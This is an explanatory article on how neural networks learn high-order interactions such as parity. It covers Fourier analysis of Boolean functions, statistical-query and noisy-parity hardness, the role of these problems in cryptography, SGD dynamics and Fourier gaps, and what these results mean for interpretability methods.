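# How neural networks learn high-order feature interactions such as parity, and what this means for interpreting them

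## What is a high-order interaction, and why is parity the extreme case?

In statistics and machine learning, a high-order interaction is a joint dependence of an output on several inputs that can't be reproduced by adding up a separate effect for each input. Two drugs interact this way if each is harmless alone but they are dangerous together. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For two bits, it is the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ. Parity is the extreme case of a high-order interaction because all the bits together determine it, but any smaller group of them carries no information about it.

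Parity is easy to define, but the usual training methods have difficulty learning it, so it shows a limit on what they can learn. It also matters for interpretability, the effort to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. Most interpretability methods study pieces of a network or its output one at a time, which can fail when features interact.

### Neural networks and their features

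A neural network is a function built from successive layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a nonlinear function, the layers together would compute only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the network could not represent interactions between inputs.

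Training sets the weights. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a program measures the network's error on a small random batch of examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and changes every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with new batches, often many thousands of times.

Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute XOR. The first computes h₁ = ReLU(b₁ + b₂), the second computes h₂ = ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. The output is 0 if both bits are 0, 1 − 0 = 1 if exactly one bit is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 if both are 1.

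The word "feature" has two meanings here. An input feature is a variable given to the network, such as a bit, a pixel or a word. An internal feature is a property that the network encodes in its activations (the numbers its neurons output on a particular input), usually as a direction in the space of those numbers. In the XOR network, the input features are b₁ and b₂. The internal features are the number of ones, which h₁ encodes, and whether both bits are 1, which h₂ encodes.

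### Every function of bits is a sum of products

The mathematics is simpler if we write a bit b as x = (−1)^b, so that 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1. XOR then becomes multiplication, because a product of ±1 values is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1.

In this coding any function f of n bits, whatever its rule, equals a sum of products of bits:

f(x) = Σ_S c_S · x_S

Here S runs over all 2ⁿ subsets of the inputs, x_S is the product of the bits in S, and the empty subset stands for a constant. O'Donnell (2021), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calls this the Fourier expansion and the numbers c_S the Fourier coefficients. The proof is a construction, and AND illustrates it. In the new coding AND is −1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both −1. The expression (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)/4 equals 1 at that input and 0 at the other three, so AND is 1 minus twice that expression. Multiplying out gives

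AND = (1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)/2.

Every input of every function has a similar on-off expression, so the method always works. No squares remain because x² = 1. Each function has only one such expansion, and XOR's is much shorter, just x₁x₂.

| b₁ | b₂ | x₁ | x₂ | XOR = x₁x₂ | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 (bit 0) | +1 (bit 0) |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 (bit 1) | +1 (bit 0) |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 (bit 1) | +1 (bit 0) |
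| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 (bit 0) | −1 (bit 1) |

If we learn that b₁ = 0, the AND must be 0, but the XOR is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 (first two rows). The same is true of the XOR if we learn that b₁ = 1.

The coefficients measure this difference. Each c_S is the average of f(x) times x_S over all inputs, so it measures how closely the output tracks x_S. When all inputs are equally likely, different products are uncorrelated, so each non-constant product adds the square of its coefficient to the variance of the output. For AND, the two single bits and the pair each add 1/4, so two thirds of the variance comes from single bits and one third from the pair. All of XOR's variance comes from the pair.

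### The order of an interaction

An interaction of order k is a part of a function that depends on k variables jointly and averages to zero over any one of them. For example, the term x₁x₂ has order 2, and with x₂ fixed, its average over the two values of x₁ is zero. Terms of order 1 are single-variable effects, which statisticians call main effects.

The definition also covers inputs that are not bits. Statisticians call the general version functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance. For independent inputs and an output with mean zero, *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) gives the terms as conditional averages. The main effect of an input is the average output given that input. The pair term is the average output given both inputs, minus their two main effects. For example, the average output of AND is 1 when x₁ = +1 and 0 when x₁ = −1. Subtracting AND's overall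 mean of 1/2 leaves a main effect of x₁/2, as in the expansion.

A function's formula is not a reliable guide to its interaction order. In 0/1 bits, AND is b₁b₂, which looks like a pure interaction, and XOR is b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂, which looks like a mixture. The variance shares are the same in either coding, but they do depend on the distribution of the data. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, point out that a product of two variables is a pure interaction only if the variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Suppose two independent bits are each 1 with probability 1/4. The XOR is then 1 with probability 1/4 if b₁ = 0 and 3/4 if b₁ = 1, and single bits account for 40% of its variance. The claim that a partial view of the bits gives no information about their parity therefore holds for fair, independent bits, but not for every distribution.

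### Parity on many bits

The two-bit argument extends to any number k of fair bits. If any k − 1 of them are fixed, the last is still a coin toss that determines whether the count of ones is odd or even, so both remain equally likely. In parity's Fourier expansion, the order-k term has coefficient 1 and all other coefficients are zero, so no sum of lower-order terms explains any of the variance.

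Researchers train networks on a version called k-sparse parity, which hides the relevant bits among irrelevant ones. Each example has n random bits, and its label is the product of a fixed set of k of them, which the learner has to discover. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, stress that a partly right guess is no help, because the product over a guessed set of bits has zero correlation with the label unless the guess is exactly right. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and 141 of the wrong ones contain two of the three correct bits. Those 141 have zero correlation with the label, just like a triple with no correct bits. This is why learning parity takes few examples but a great deal of computation.

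Parity is also as sensitive as a function can be, since flipping any one relevant bit reverses the answer. If each bit flips independently with probability η, the parity of k bits changes with probability (1 − (1 − 2η)^k)/2 (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). At 5% noise, a parity of ten bits changes about 33% of the time, compared with 5% for a function that copies one bit.

Parity has been a test case since 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of an early kind of neural network. This network adds up the weighted outputs of simple detectors and compares the total with a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that it cannot compute the parity of n inputs unless at least one detector connects to all n. The Fourier expansion gives a short proof. If every detector connects to fewer than n inputs, each one is a weighted sum of products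 of fewer than n bits, and so is the total. The total's coefficient on the product of all n bits is therefore zero. This coefficient is the average, over all inputs, of the total times the parity, which would be positive if the total always had the same sign as the parity. With n = 2, this means no threshold on a weighted sum of two bits gives their XOR.

The theorem doesn't apply to neurons that connect to every input, and researchers already knew in 1969 that networks of neurons could compute any function of bits. This didn't settle whether a general training procedure would find the right weights, and parity is still a standard way to study that question. Barak and colleagues used parity to study ordinary two-layer networks and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

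### Real tasks mix orders

Few useful functions look like pure parity. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, so three quarters of its variance comes from single bits and one quarter from the product of all three.

The same analysis applies to language models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks subsets of the words in a text and records the model's output each time. The output is then a function of n bits, one per word, so it has a Fourier expansion. In the paper's running example, "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns a sentiment classifier's score from positive to negative, because the praise depends on "never" and "fails" together. Across the paper's tasks, a small number of interactions accounted for much of the output, and most of these involved fewer than five inputs.

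In these models, large interactions also tend to come with large terms over subsets of the same inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) listed the largest Fourier coefficients in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each coefficient's set of inputs, it checked what share of the subsets formed by removing one input were also on the list. The average share was consistently above 80%. This slightly overstates the pattern, because a single-input term counts as fully accompanied whenever the constant is on the list. Still, it is far from parity, where the highest-order term is the only one. Parity is better seen as a worst case than as a model of ordinary data, and results about it apply to real tasks only to the extent that those tasks contain large terms without lower-order ones over the same inputs.

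### Three meanings of "decomposable"

Whether interactions make a network hard to decompose depends on what counts as a part. Researchers use "decomposable" for at least three properties, and a network can have one without the others.

A network is additive over its input features if its output is a sum of effects, one per input, with no interactions of order 2 or higher. Statisticians call such a function a generalized additive model. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) treats it as the special case of functional ANOVA that keeps only the main effects. For two independent, uniformly random input bits, main effects explain two thirds of the variance of AND and none of the variance of XOR.

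Additivity over internal features is a different matter, and it needs a picture of how activations encode things. In the standard one, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out, the activations of a layer are a weighted sum of m directions. Each direction stands for one internal feature, and its multiplier is the value of that feature on the current input. Three terms go with this picture:

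- Superposition is the encoding of more features than there are neurons, by directions that overlap slightly.
- A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property, named in advance, from a network's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned dictionary.

Even when the activations are a sum of feature directions, the output need not be a sum of the features' effects, because the later layers are nonlinear. To measure the difference, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes switching SAE features on and off in random combinations, fitting the best sum of individual effects to the model's behavior, and reporting the share of variance the fit leaves unexplained. If the features are switched independently, this is exactly the share of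 variance due to interactions of order 2 and higher. It is the same variance split as for AND and XOR, with SAE features in place of bits. Features can also combine within the activations themselves. *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of features to the SAE's sum, and reports that a product of "coffee" and "star" features picks out text about Starbucks.

The remaining property concerns the weights. A network is decomposable in this sense if its weights can be split into parts that a person can understand one by one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to split a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters this way. They trained simple parts to add up to the original weights, with as few of them as possible needed on any given input. The output had to stay close to the original when any combination of the unneeded parts was removed,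 including combinations picked to do the most damage.

The two-neuron XOR network fails the first of these tests completely and passes the other two. No part of its output is a sum of effects of b₁ and b₂. But the output is exactly h₁ − 2h₂, a sum of effects of two internal features, and each neuron's weights make sense on their own. h₁ counts the ones, and h₂ responds only when both bits are on. A linear probe on h₁ and h₂ reads the XOR without error, which Minsky and Papert's theorem shows is impossible for a linear probe on the raw bits.

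## Why does parity need few examples but so much computation?

Parity needs few examples because each one eliminates about half of the remaining wrong answers. In the earlier example, there are 19,600 possible triples (n = 50, k = 3). On a random example with a correct label, the product over a wrong triple matches the label half the time. After 15 examples, the expected number of wrong triples that match every label is 19,599/2¹⁵, or about 0.6. After 20 examples, it is below 0.02.

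The computation goes into finding the triple that matches the examples. A program can check all 19,600 triples in an instant, but for fixed k the number of candidate sets grows like n^k. The number of examples needed grows only like k log n. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, 90 examples are almost always enough to identify the right set, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to check.

With parity, a partly right guess has zero correlation with the label, so a learner can't avoid most of this search by starting with a rough guess and improving it.

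### Why a nearly right guess doesn't help

To show that two different parities are uncorrelated, let S be the hidden set and T a guess, and multiply their parities, x_S and x_T. Any bit in both sets appears squared and drops out, because x² = 1. This leaves the product of the bits that belong to exactly one of the sets. If S and T differ, there is at least one such bit. It is +1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the other bits are, so the product averages to zero. This average is the correlation between the two parities, and mathematicians call functions with zero correlation orthogonal.

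Suppose the hidden triple is {1, 2, 3}. Multiplying the label by the parity of the guess {1, 2, 4} gives x₃x₄, while the guess {7, 8, 9} gives a product of six different bits. Both products average to zero over all inputs, so each guess matches the label on exactly half of them.

Orthogonality is also why so few examples are enough. It makes every wrong guess wrong half the time, so each one soon fails on some example. But a learner that measures only a guess's average performance gets the same score, zero, for every wrong guess.

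### Learning from averages

Many learning methods use data only through averages. In 1998 the computer scientist Michael Kearns described them with the statistical query (SQ) model. An SQ algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ over the data, with an error of at most a tolerance τ. It never receives individual examples. Within the tolerance, the error can be whatever is least helpful to the algorithm. The algorithm can use each answer to choose its next query.

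Kearns proved that SQ algorithms can't learn parities efficiently. On n bits, some parity will always require exponentially many queries, unless the tolerance is itself exponentially small. Orthogonality gives a short argument for this. Because the label y is always +1 or −1, any query has the form

φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x),

where a(x) is the mean of φ(x, 1) and φ(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. If the hidden set is S, then y = x_S, and the exact answer to the query is

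average of a(x) + average of b(x)·x_S.

Only the second term depends on S, and it is the Fourier coefficient of b on S. The squares of b's Fourier coefficients add up to the average of b², which is at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ² sets can have a coefficient with absolute value above τ. If S is any other set, the average of a(x) alone is an acceptable answer, and the algorithm learns only that S is not one of those sets.

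With τ = 0.1, each query eliminates fewer than 100 triples, so the 19,600 triples require nearly 200 queries. Greater accuracy reduces the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. Each query therefore needs about 100 examples at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 0.01 about two queries are enough but each needs about 10,000 examples. Both come to roughly 20,000 evaluations, about one per triple. For fixed k and τ, the number of queries grows like n^k.

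Gradient descent fits this model because it changes each weight according to the average, over examples, of the error's derivative with respect to that weight, and that derivative is a function of x and y. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, note that the model directly covers gradient descent on the full data set. For SGD, which averages over small batches, they cite a 2021 proof by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues that the same hardness holds under limits on batch size and gradient precision. When k is 2 or 3, n^k steps are still practical, and SGD does learn such parities.

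### Gaussian elimination

An algorithm that uses single examples can be much faster. In 0/1 bits, parity is a linear equation modulo 2, meaning that 1 + 1 = 0. Let s_j be 1 if bit j is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one equation in the unknowns s₁, …, s_n. With n = 3, suppose the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 1 and 0:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

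Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden set is {1, 3}.

Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for solving linear equations, can find the hidden set from slightly more than n examples in about n³ steps, whatever the set's size k. For n = 50 that is about 125,000 steps, even if the hidden set has 25 bits and there are more than 10¹⁴ candidates.

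Neural networks can do this too, if someone designs them for it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) cites 2020 work by Abbe and Colin Sandon, which implies that SGD can learn any parity if the architecture and starting weights are sufficiently contrived. The training steps then carry out a general-purpose computation, which can include Gaussian elimination. So parity is hard for methods that use only noisy averages and for ordinary networks with no algorithm built into them, but not for every network that SGD trains.

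### Parity with noisy labels

Gaussian elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because adding equations also adds their errors. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of t equations is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2η)^t)/2. With n = 50, solving for one unknown typically means adding about 25 equations. At 10% noise, such a sum is right about 50.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

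We could instead draw 50 examples at random, hope that all their labels are right, solve the equations, and test the answer on other examples. At 10% noise, about one set of 50 in 200 is free of errors, so this is practical for n = 50. For n = 500, only about one set in 10²³ is. In general, the chance is roughly e^(−ηn), where η is the noise rate. If η is (log n)/n, the chance is about 1/n, so we expect to need about n sets. According to *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026), Gaussian elimination takes polynomial time in this range, but no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm even for a noise rate of (log² n)/n.

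Unlike the algebraic shortcut, exhaustive search still works well when some labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the right triple still matches 90% of them, while wrong triples match about half, so a little over 100 examples are enough to find the right triple among the 19,600 possible ones.

Researchers call the general problem learning parity with noise (LPN). In its standard form, the hidden set can be any of the 2ⁿ subsets of the n input bits. The noisy-parity conjecture is that no algorithm solves LPN in time polynomial in n when the noise rate is a constant, such as 10%.

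The fastest known method, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), which is only slightly faster than trying all 2ⁿ subsets. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) describe it in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*. The method splits the n positions into about ½ log₂ n blocks and groups examples with identical bits in the last block. Adding one example in a group to each of the others turns that block into zeros. The method repeats this for the other blocks until it finds equations with a single unknown, each the sum of about √n original equations. For n = 400 and 10% noise, a sum of 20 equations is right about 50.6% of the time, and a majority vote over many such sums recovers the unknown. But the method also needs 2^(O(n/log n)) examples, because enough of them must agree on whole blocks.

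A 2005 variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky needs only n^(1+γ) examples, for a small constant γ, but takes longer. In September 2026 Kothari and colleagues wrote that these two results were still the best after more than 20 years.

### What cryptography builds on it

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is useful in cryptography because its problems are easy to create and hard to solve. Anyone who knows the hidden set can produce noisy examples with a few additions. Kothari and colleagues list pseudorandom generators, secret-key encryption, message authentication and zero-knowledge proofs among its uses. Public-key encryption needs less noise than these uses. *Beyond LWE* (2026) cites a public-key scheme by Michael Alekhnovich with a noise rate of about 1/√n.

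LPN is also the problem of decoding a random linear code, which means recovering a message from a corrupted copy. *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (Shiu, 2026) describes LPN as critical to the security of HQC and Classic McEliece, two encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. It reports that the best classical attacks take exponential time at the sizes of interest. Shiu's quantum method is unlikely to recover the hidden set directly, but it produces new noisy examples that might help reduce the problem step by step.

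The evidence for the conjecture is mostly that attempts to refute it have failed. Cryptographers would prefer a proof that random instances of LPN are at least as hard as the hardest instances of some other problem. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, treat this as a central open question. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) points out that the partial results so far don't rule out quasipolynomial algorithms, which take time around n^(log n), at the noise rates cryptographers use.

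*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that researchers announced refutations of several famous hardness conjectures within a few weeks in October 2026. The fact that a conjecture has gone unrefuted for years is now weaker evidence that it is true. One of the conjectures was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once, takes time exponential in the number of variables. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't imply a polynomial one for learning parity with noise (LPN), so the noisy-parity conjecture survives this refutation.

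In November Anthropic reported a quasipolynomial-time quantum attack on some versions of learning with errors (LWE), a relative of LPN that uses larger numbers in place of bits. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits extra algebraic structure in those versions, and Anthropic found no better attack on LWE without that structure. Standard LPN also lacks it. The conjecture therefore still stands in late 2026, but it is unproved, and its age is less reassuring than it was a year earlier.

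Statistical query (SQ) algorithms provably can't learn parity efficiently, even from clean labels. Label noise makes little difference to them. At noise rate η, it multiplies the part of each answer that depends on the hidden set by 1 − 2η, which an algorithm can correct for. So if gradient descent that uses only averages over examples could learn all parities efficiently from clean labels, it could also solve learning parity with noise (LPN).

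### One fixed parity

Kearns's theorem shows that for any given algorithm, some parity in the class is hard, but not that any particular parity is hard. For example, there is only one parity of all n bits, so an algorithm could output it without making a single query. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why ordinary neural networks fail to learn this function from examples once n is even moderately large.

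In 2022, Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera proved that fixed parities are hard to learn under assumptions about the symmetry of the training method, but their proof requires many possible hidden sets of size k. It works for k = n/2 but not for k = n.

Shoshani and Shamir cover the missing case, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a network can represent any parity of k bits with k + 1 hidden neurons, since the answer depends only on how many of the relevant bits are 1. Their theorem concerns whether training finds suitable weights, and it has these assumptions:

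- The inputs are uniformly random, and each step uses the exact average gradient over all of them.
- The starting weights are random Gaussian numbers, and each step adds fresh Gaussian noise of the same variance.
- The loss, which training tries to reduce, is minus the average of the output times the label. It is 0 for a network that always outputs 0, and −1 for one that computes the parity.

Under these conditions, if k is large enough, the loss after training is within e^(−k/18) of zero with overwhelming probability. This can change only if the number of steps, or another setting such as the number of neurons, is exponential in k.

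Learning parity takes so much computation because the gradient contains almost no signal. Apart from a factor for the input, the gradient for a neuron's weights is the average of the parity multiplied by a switch that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. This average is a Fourier coefficient of the switch. Shoshani and Shamir prove that for random Gaussian weights and no bias term, the mean square of this coefficient is below 6e^(−k/4).

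The proof starts by writing the square as an average over two independent inputs, x and x′. The chance that a random neuron is active on both depends only on the angle between them, so it is a power series in (x·x′)/n. When expanded, the terms with a power below k give only products of fewer than k different bits, which can't correlate with a parity of k bits. Only the terms with a power of k or higher remain, and they are tiny.

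A neuron's coefficient can shrink as slowly as a power of 1/k if the neuron gives equal weight to the k relevant bits and none to the others. But random weights almost never come close to these weights, and the gradient is too small to guide them there. The added noise then dominates, so the weights follow nearly a random walk.

The constants in the theorem are loose. With 2,000 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 1,000 steps and noise of variance 1, it applies only when k is about 1,500 or more, although training fails in practice at much smaller k. The theorem also uses a nonstandard loss, but Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result with squared error for a single ReLU neuron. The theorem does not extend to every network of this shape, because Abbe and Boix-Adsera showed that noisy gradient descent can learn the full parity slightly better than chance with a bump-shaped nonlinear function and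 integer starting weights.

### Hard to learn without bad minima

An older explanation for why training fails is that gradient descent gets stuck in spurious local minima. These are settings of the weights where no small change reduces the error, even though other settings have lower error. If parity created many such minima, this would explain why training fails.

Furman and colleagues show that parity can also be hard for tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines the outputs of the nodes below it. A node's output is linear in each of its two inputs when the other is fixed, so its basic operation is multiplication. A tree with an XOR at each node computes the parity of all n bits. Because these networks can represent every parity, Kearns's theorem applies to them as it does to ordinary networks.

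Their main theorem, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean, holds for every function that a given tree can represent. Any local minimum is a global one if no other weights that compute the same function have a smaller sum of squares. In the idealized case of infinitely small training steps, weights that start with this property keep it. Even without the property, every point that isn't optimal has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises.

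In one analysis, the obstacle to learning parity is a saddle point, where the error surface is flat but some direction eventually leads down. It occurs when every entry of every node is ½. The analysis calls this a "halfway" learned solution, although the network there gives both answers equal weight on every input. Near an ordinary saddle, the error can fall in proportion to the square of the distance moved, but near this one it can fall at most in proportion to the distance to the power n/2 + 1. For n = 16 that is the ninth power, so a move of 0.1 lowers the error by roughly a billionth, compared with a hundredth at an ordinary saddle.

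The error can't fall until the output has some correlation with the full parity, which is orthogonal to every function that ignores even one of its bits. So each of the n/2 lowest nodes has to transmit something about its two bits, and the top node has to start favoring one answer over the other. If only some of these n/2 + 1 nodes change, the correlation stays at zero. If they all change by a small amount ε, the correlation is still only about ε^(n/2 + 1), because the changes multiply.

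Furman and colleagues don't prove that training passes near this saddle, or that the saddle accounts for all of the difficulty. Tree tensor networks also differ from ordinary ReLU networks, some of which do have bad minima. But the example shows that a function can be hard to learn even if its error landscape has no bad minima.

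## How does gradient descent find the hidden bits, and at what cost?

Ordinary networks learn parity when the hidden set is small. Gradient descent finds the hidden bits because the average gradient is slightly larger for the weights on relevant inputs than for those on the others. In a single step on a small batch, random variation between examples hides this difference, but it adds up over many steps. The main requirement is enough examples to average out the variation, and that number grows roughly like n^(k−1).

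### Ordinary networks learn small parities

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities with 10, 20 or 30 input bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 mattered. Six kinds were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons and either ReLU or z^k activations. Eight used zigzag, polynomial or sine activations that let a single neuron compute a parity. The last kind, PolyNet, multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs.

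They combined each kind with eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions. Every batch contained newly drawn examples, so memorizing old ones didn't help. A combination counted as a success if at least 20% of 25 trials reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples, using the best of four learning rates (the size of the training steps). Every combination succeeded within 100,000 steps. The 20% threshold is lenient, but luck can't explain even one perfect score on 8,192 examples. Training was also very reliable when the batches were large enough.

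Two networks with only k hidden neurons and a small transformer were more fragile. All three needed batches of at least 16 examples, and the transformer also needed Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight.

In almost all the networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The exceptions were the networks with 100 or 1,000 z^k neurons, whose error fell steadily from the start.

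On these small problems, the number of steps grew like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. This is close to the limit for statistical query algorithms. But the exponent was larger at larger n, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training stays near the limit as problems grow.

### Why it isn't a random search

Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the idea that training tries sets of bits at random until it hits the right one, although such a search would also produce a long plateau and a sudden drop.

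None of a million training runs finished very early. Some should have if training were a random search in which every guess had the same chance of being right, because such a search is most likely to succeed on its first guess. The finishing time also depended mostly on the starting weights. It stayed similar when training was repeated from the same weights with different random examples, whereas a random search would finish at a new time whenever its random choices changed.

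If the neurons were searching at random, training time would also fall in proportion to the number of neurons. To test this, the experiments varied the number of hidden neurons from 1 to 3 million, with k = 3 and n = 30, 40 or 50, and ran each setting 1,000 times. Beyond a moderate width, extra neurons hardly reduced the typical training time, although they made very slow runs rarer. The worsening of the exponent as n grows is also evidence against random search, because trying sets of k bits at random would keep the same exponent at every n.

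The networks weren't carrying out Gaussian elimination either, since that method fails when labels are wrong. With n = 50 and k = 3, a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons still found the relevant bits when 49% of the labels were flipped. Training took far longer, because noise at this level shrinks the useful part of every average to 2% of its noiseless size. We would expect training to need about 2,500 times as many examples as a result.

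### The signal in the first gradient

To see where the information comes from, take a single ReLU neuron with weights w₁, …, w_n and the loss −y × output. As in the theorem by Shoshani and Shamir, the average gradient for w_i is

−(average of y · x_i · g(x)),

where g(x) is a switch that is 1 if w·x > 0 and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels xᵢ if it is one of the k hidden bits, leaving a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, xᵢ joins the product, which then has k + 1 bits. So, apart from its sign, the gradient for wᵢ is a Fourier coefficient of the switch, of order k − 1 if bit i is relevant and k + 1 if it is not. For example, if the hidden set is {1, 2}, the gradient for w₁ is the switch's coefficient on x₂, and the gradient for w₃ is its coefficient on x₁x₂x₃.

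Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between these coefficients a Fourier gap. When all the starting weights are +1 or −1, the switch is a majority vote over the bits, with some bits flipped, and its coefficients have exact formulas. Their typical sizes are n^(−(k−1)/2) and n^(−(k+1)/2). For n = 100 and k = 2, these are 0.1 and 0.001.

The larger number comes from how often a single bit affects a majority vote. This happens only when the other bits are tied, which has a probability of roughly 1/√n. With 101 bits, the exact probability is 0.080. The switch takes the values 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, which halves the coefficient to 0.040. The coefficient on three bits is 0.0004, which is 99 times smaller.

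Training has to estimate these averages from examples. With 10,000 examples, the random error in each average is about 0.007, so the two relevant weights, with gradients of about 0.04, stand out from the other 99. With k = 4, the gradients fall to 0.0004 for the relevant weights and 0.000012 for the others, and it takes about 100 million examples to distinguish the relevant weights as clearly. In general, the error has to fall below n^(−(k−1)/2), which takes at least around n^(k−1) examples.

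The gap also depends on details unrelated to parity. A majority vote has no Fourier coefficients of even order, so both kinds of gradient are zero when k is odd. Adding a constant to the neuron's weighted sum removes this symmetry and restores the signal. Without the constant, some of the networks fail for odd k.

A smooth nonlinear activation can also remove the signal. If the activation is z², its derivative is 2z, and for z = w·x this is a weighted sum of single bits, with no terms above order 1. When a layer of such neurons is trained on its own, its gradient therefore contains no information about a parity of four bits. But when Barak and colleagues trained two such layers together, the network learned four-bit parities in all ten trials. With two layers, the first layer's gradient includes a factor from the second, which supplies the missing higher-order terms.

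### How progress builds up behind a flat loss

A large enough first batch reveals all the hidden bits at once. Barak and colleagues use this to prove that SGD can train a ReLU network with about 2^k hidden neurons to compute any parity of an even number k of bits. In their proof, the first SGD step replaces the starting weights with the gradient, which is large only on the relevant bits. SGD then trains only the output weights. The network needs about 2^k neurons because the proof relies on neurons whose k relevant weights all start with suitable signs, and a random neuron has those signs with probability about 2^(−k).

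The proof requires batches of around n^k examples, but the experiments also worked with batches of one, probably because small steps add up. In the 101-bit XOR problem, each new example pushes a relevant weight in a consistent direction by 0.04 on average, with random variation of about 0.7 (both in units of the learning rate). The consistent part grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 examples, the consistent part totals 4 and the random part is typically 7. After 10,000 examples, they are 400 and 70.

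This calculation treats the gradient as fixed, although it changes as the weights move. Barak and colleagues suspect that these changes cause the worsening exponents at larger n. But the changes sometimes help. In their experiments, the Fourier gap of a single neuron with a sine activation grew during training, which their theory doesn't explain.

The loss hardly moves during this build-up, and a simplified PolyNet shows why. Suppose the network has 400 inputs in four blocks of 100, with one relevant bit in each block. It computes a weighted sum for each block and multiplies the four sums. All weights start at 1, and training follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps.

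The gradient is zero for the irrelevant weights, so they stay at 1. For each relevant weight, the gradient's size equals the product of the other three relevant weights, so all four stay equal and their shared value w grows at the rate w³. But the 99 irrelevant bits in each block add up to a random total, typically about 10 in magnitude. Until w is comparable to that total, the sign of each block's weighted sum is nearly random, and the product of the four signs is even closer to random.

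Solving the equation for w shows that halfway through training, w has grown by 41% but the error is still 49.97%. The error first drops below 49% when w reaches 5, after 96% of the time the network takes to reach zero error. For k ≥ 3, Barak and colleagues prove that the share of training left after the plateau shrinks at least as fast as (n/k)^(1−k/2).

Progress can be measured in the weights before it appears in the loss or accuracy. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, max |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|. It rose throughout the plateau, clearly faster than it would under random variation alone. Someone who records only the loss or accuracy can't tell a network that is about to learn the parity from one that has learned nothing.

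### How much depends on the starting weights

The exact formulas for the Fourier gap apply only when the starting weights are all ±1, but most networks start from uniform or Gaussian random weights. Barak and colleagues computed the gap numerically for those weights, using all 32,768 possible inputs of 15 bits. A good share of random neurons had gaps comparable to those of a majority vote, but this calculation is too small to establish what happens when k is large.

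For Gaussian weights, Shoshani and Shamir's bound is too loose to contradict the experiments at k = 4, but it shows that we can't rely on the same mechanism to learn parities of hundreds of bits.

The choice between ±1 and Gaussian weights matters most for the parity of all n bits. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn this function perfectly in a number of steps polynomial in n if its first-layer weights start at random values of ±1. Training fails with Gaussian starting weights, as in the theorem by Shoshani and Shamir.

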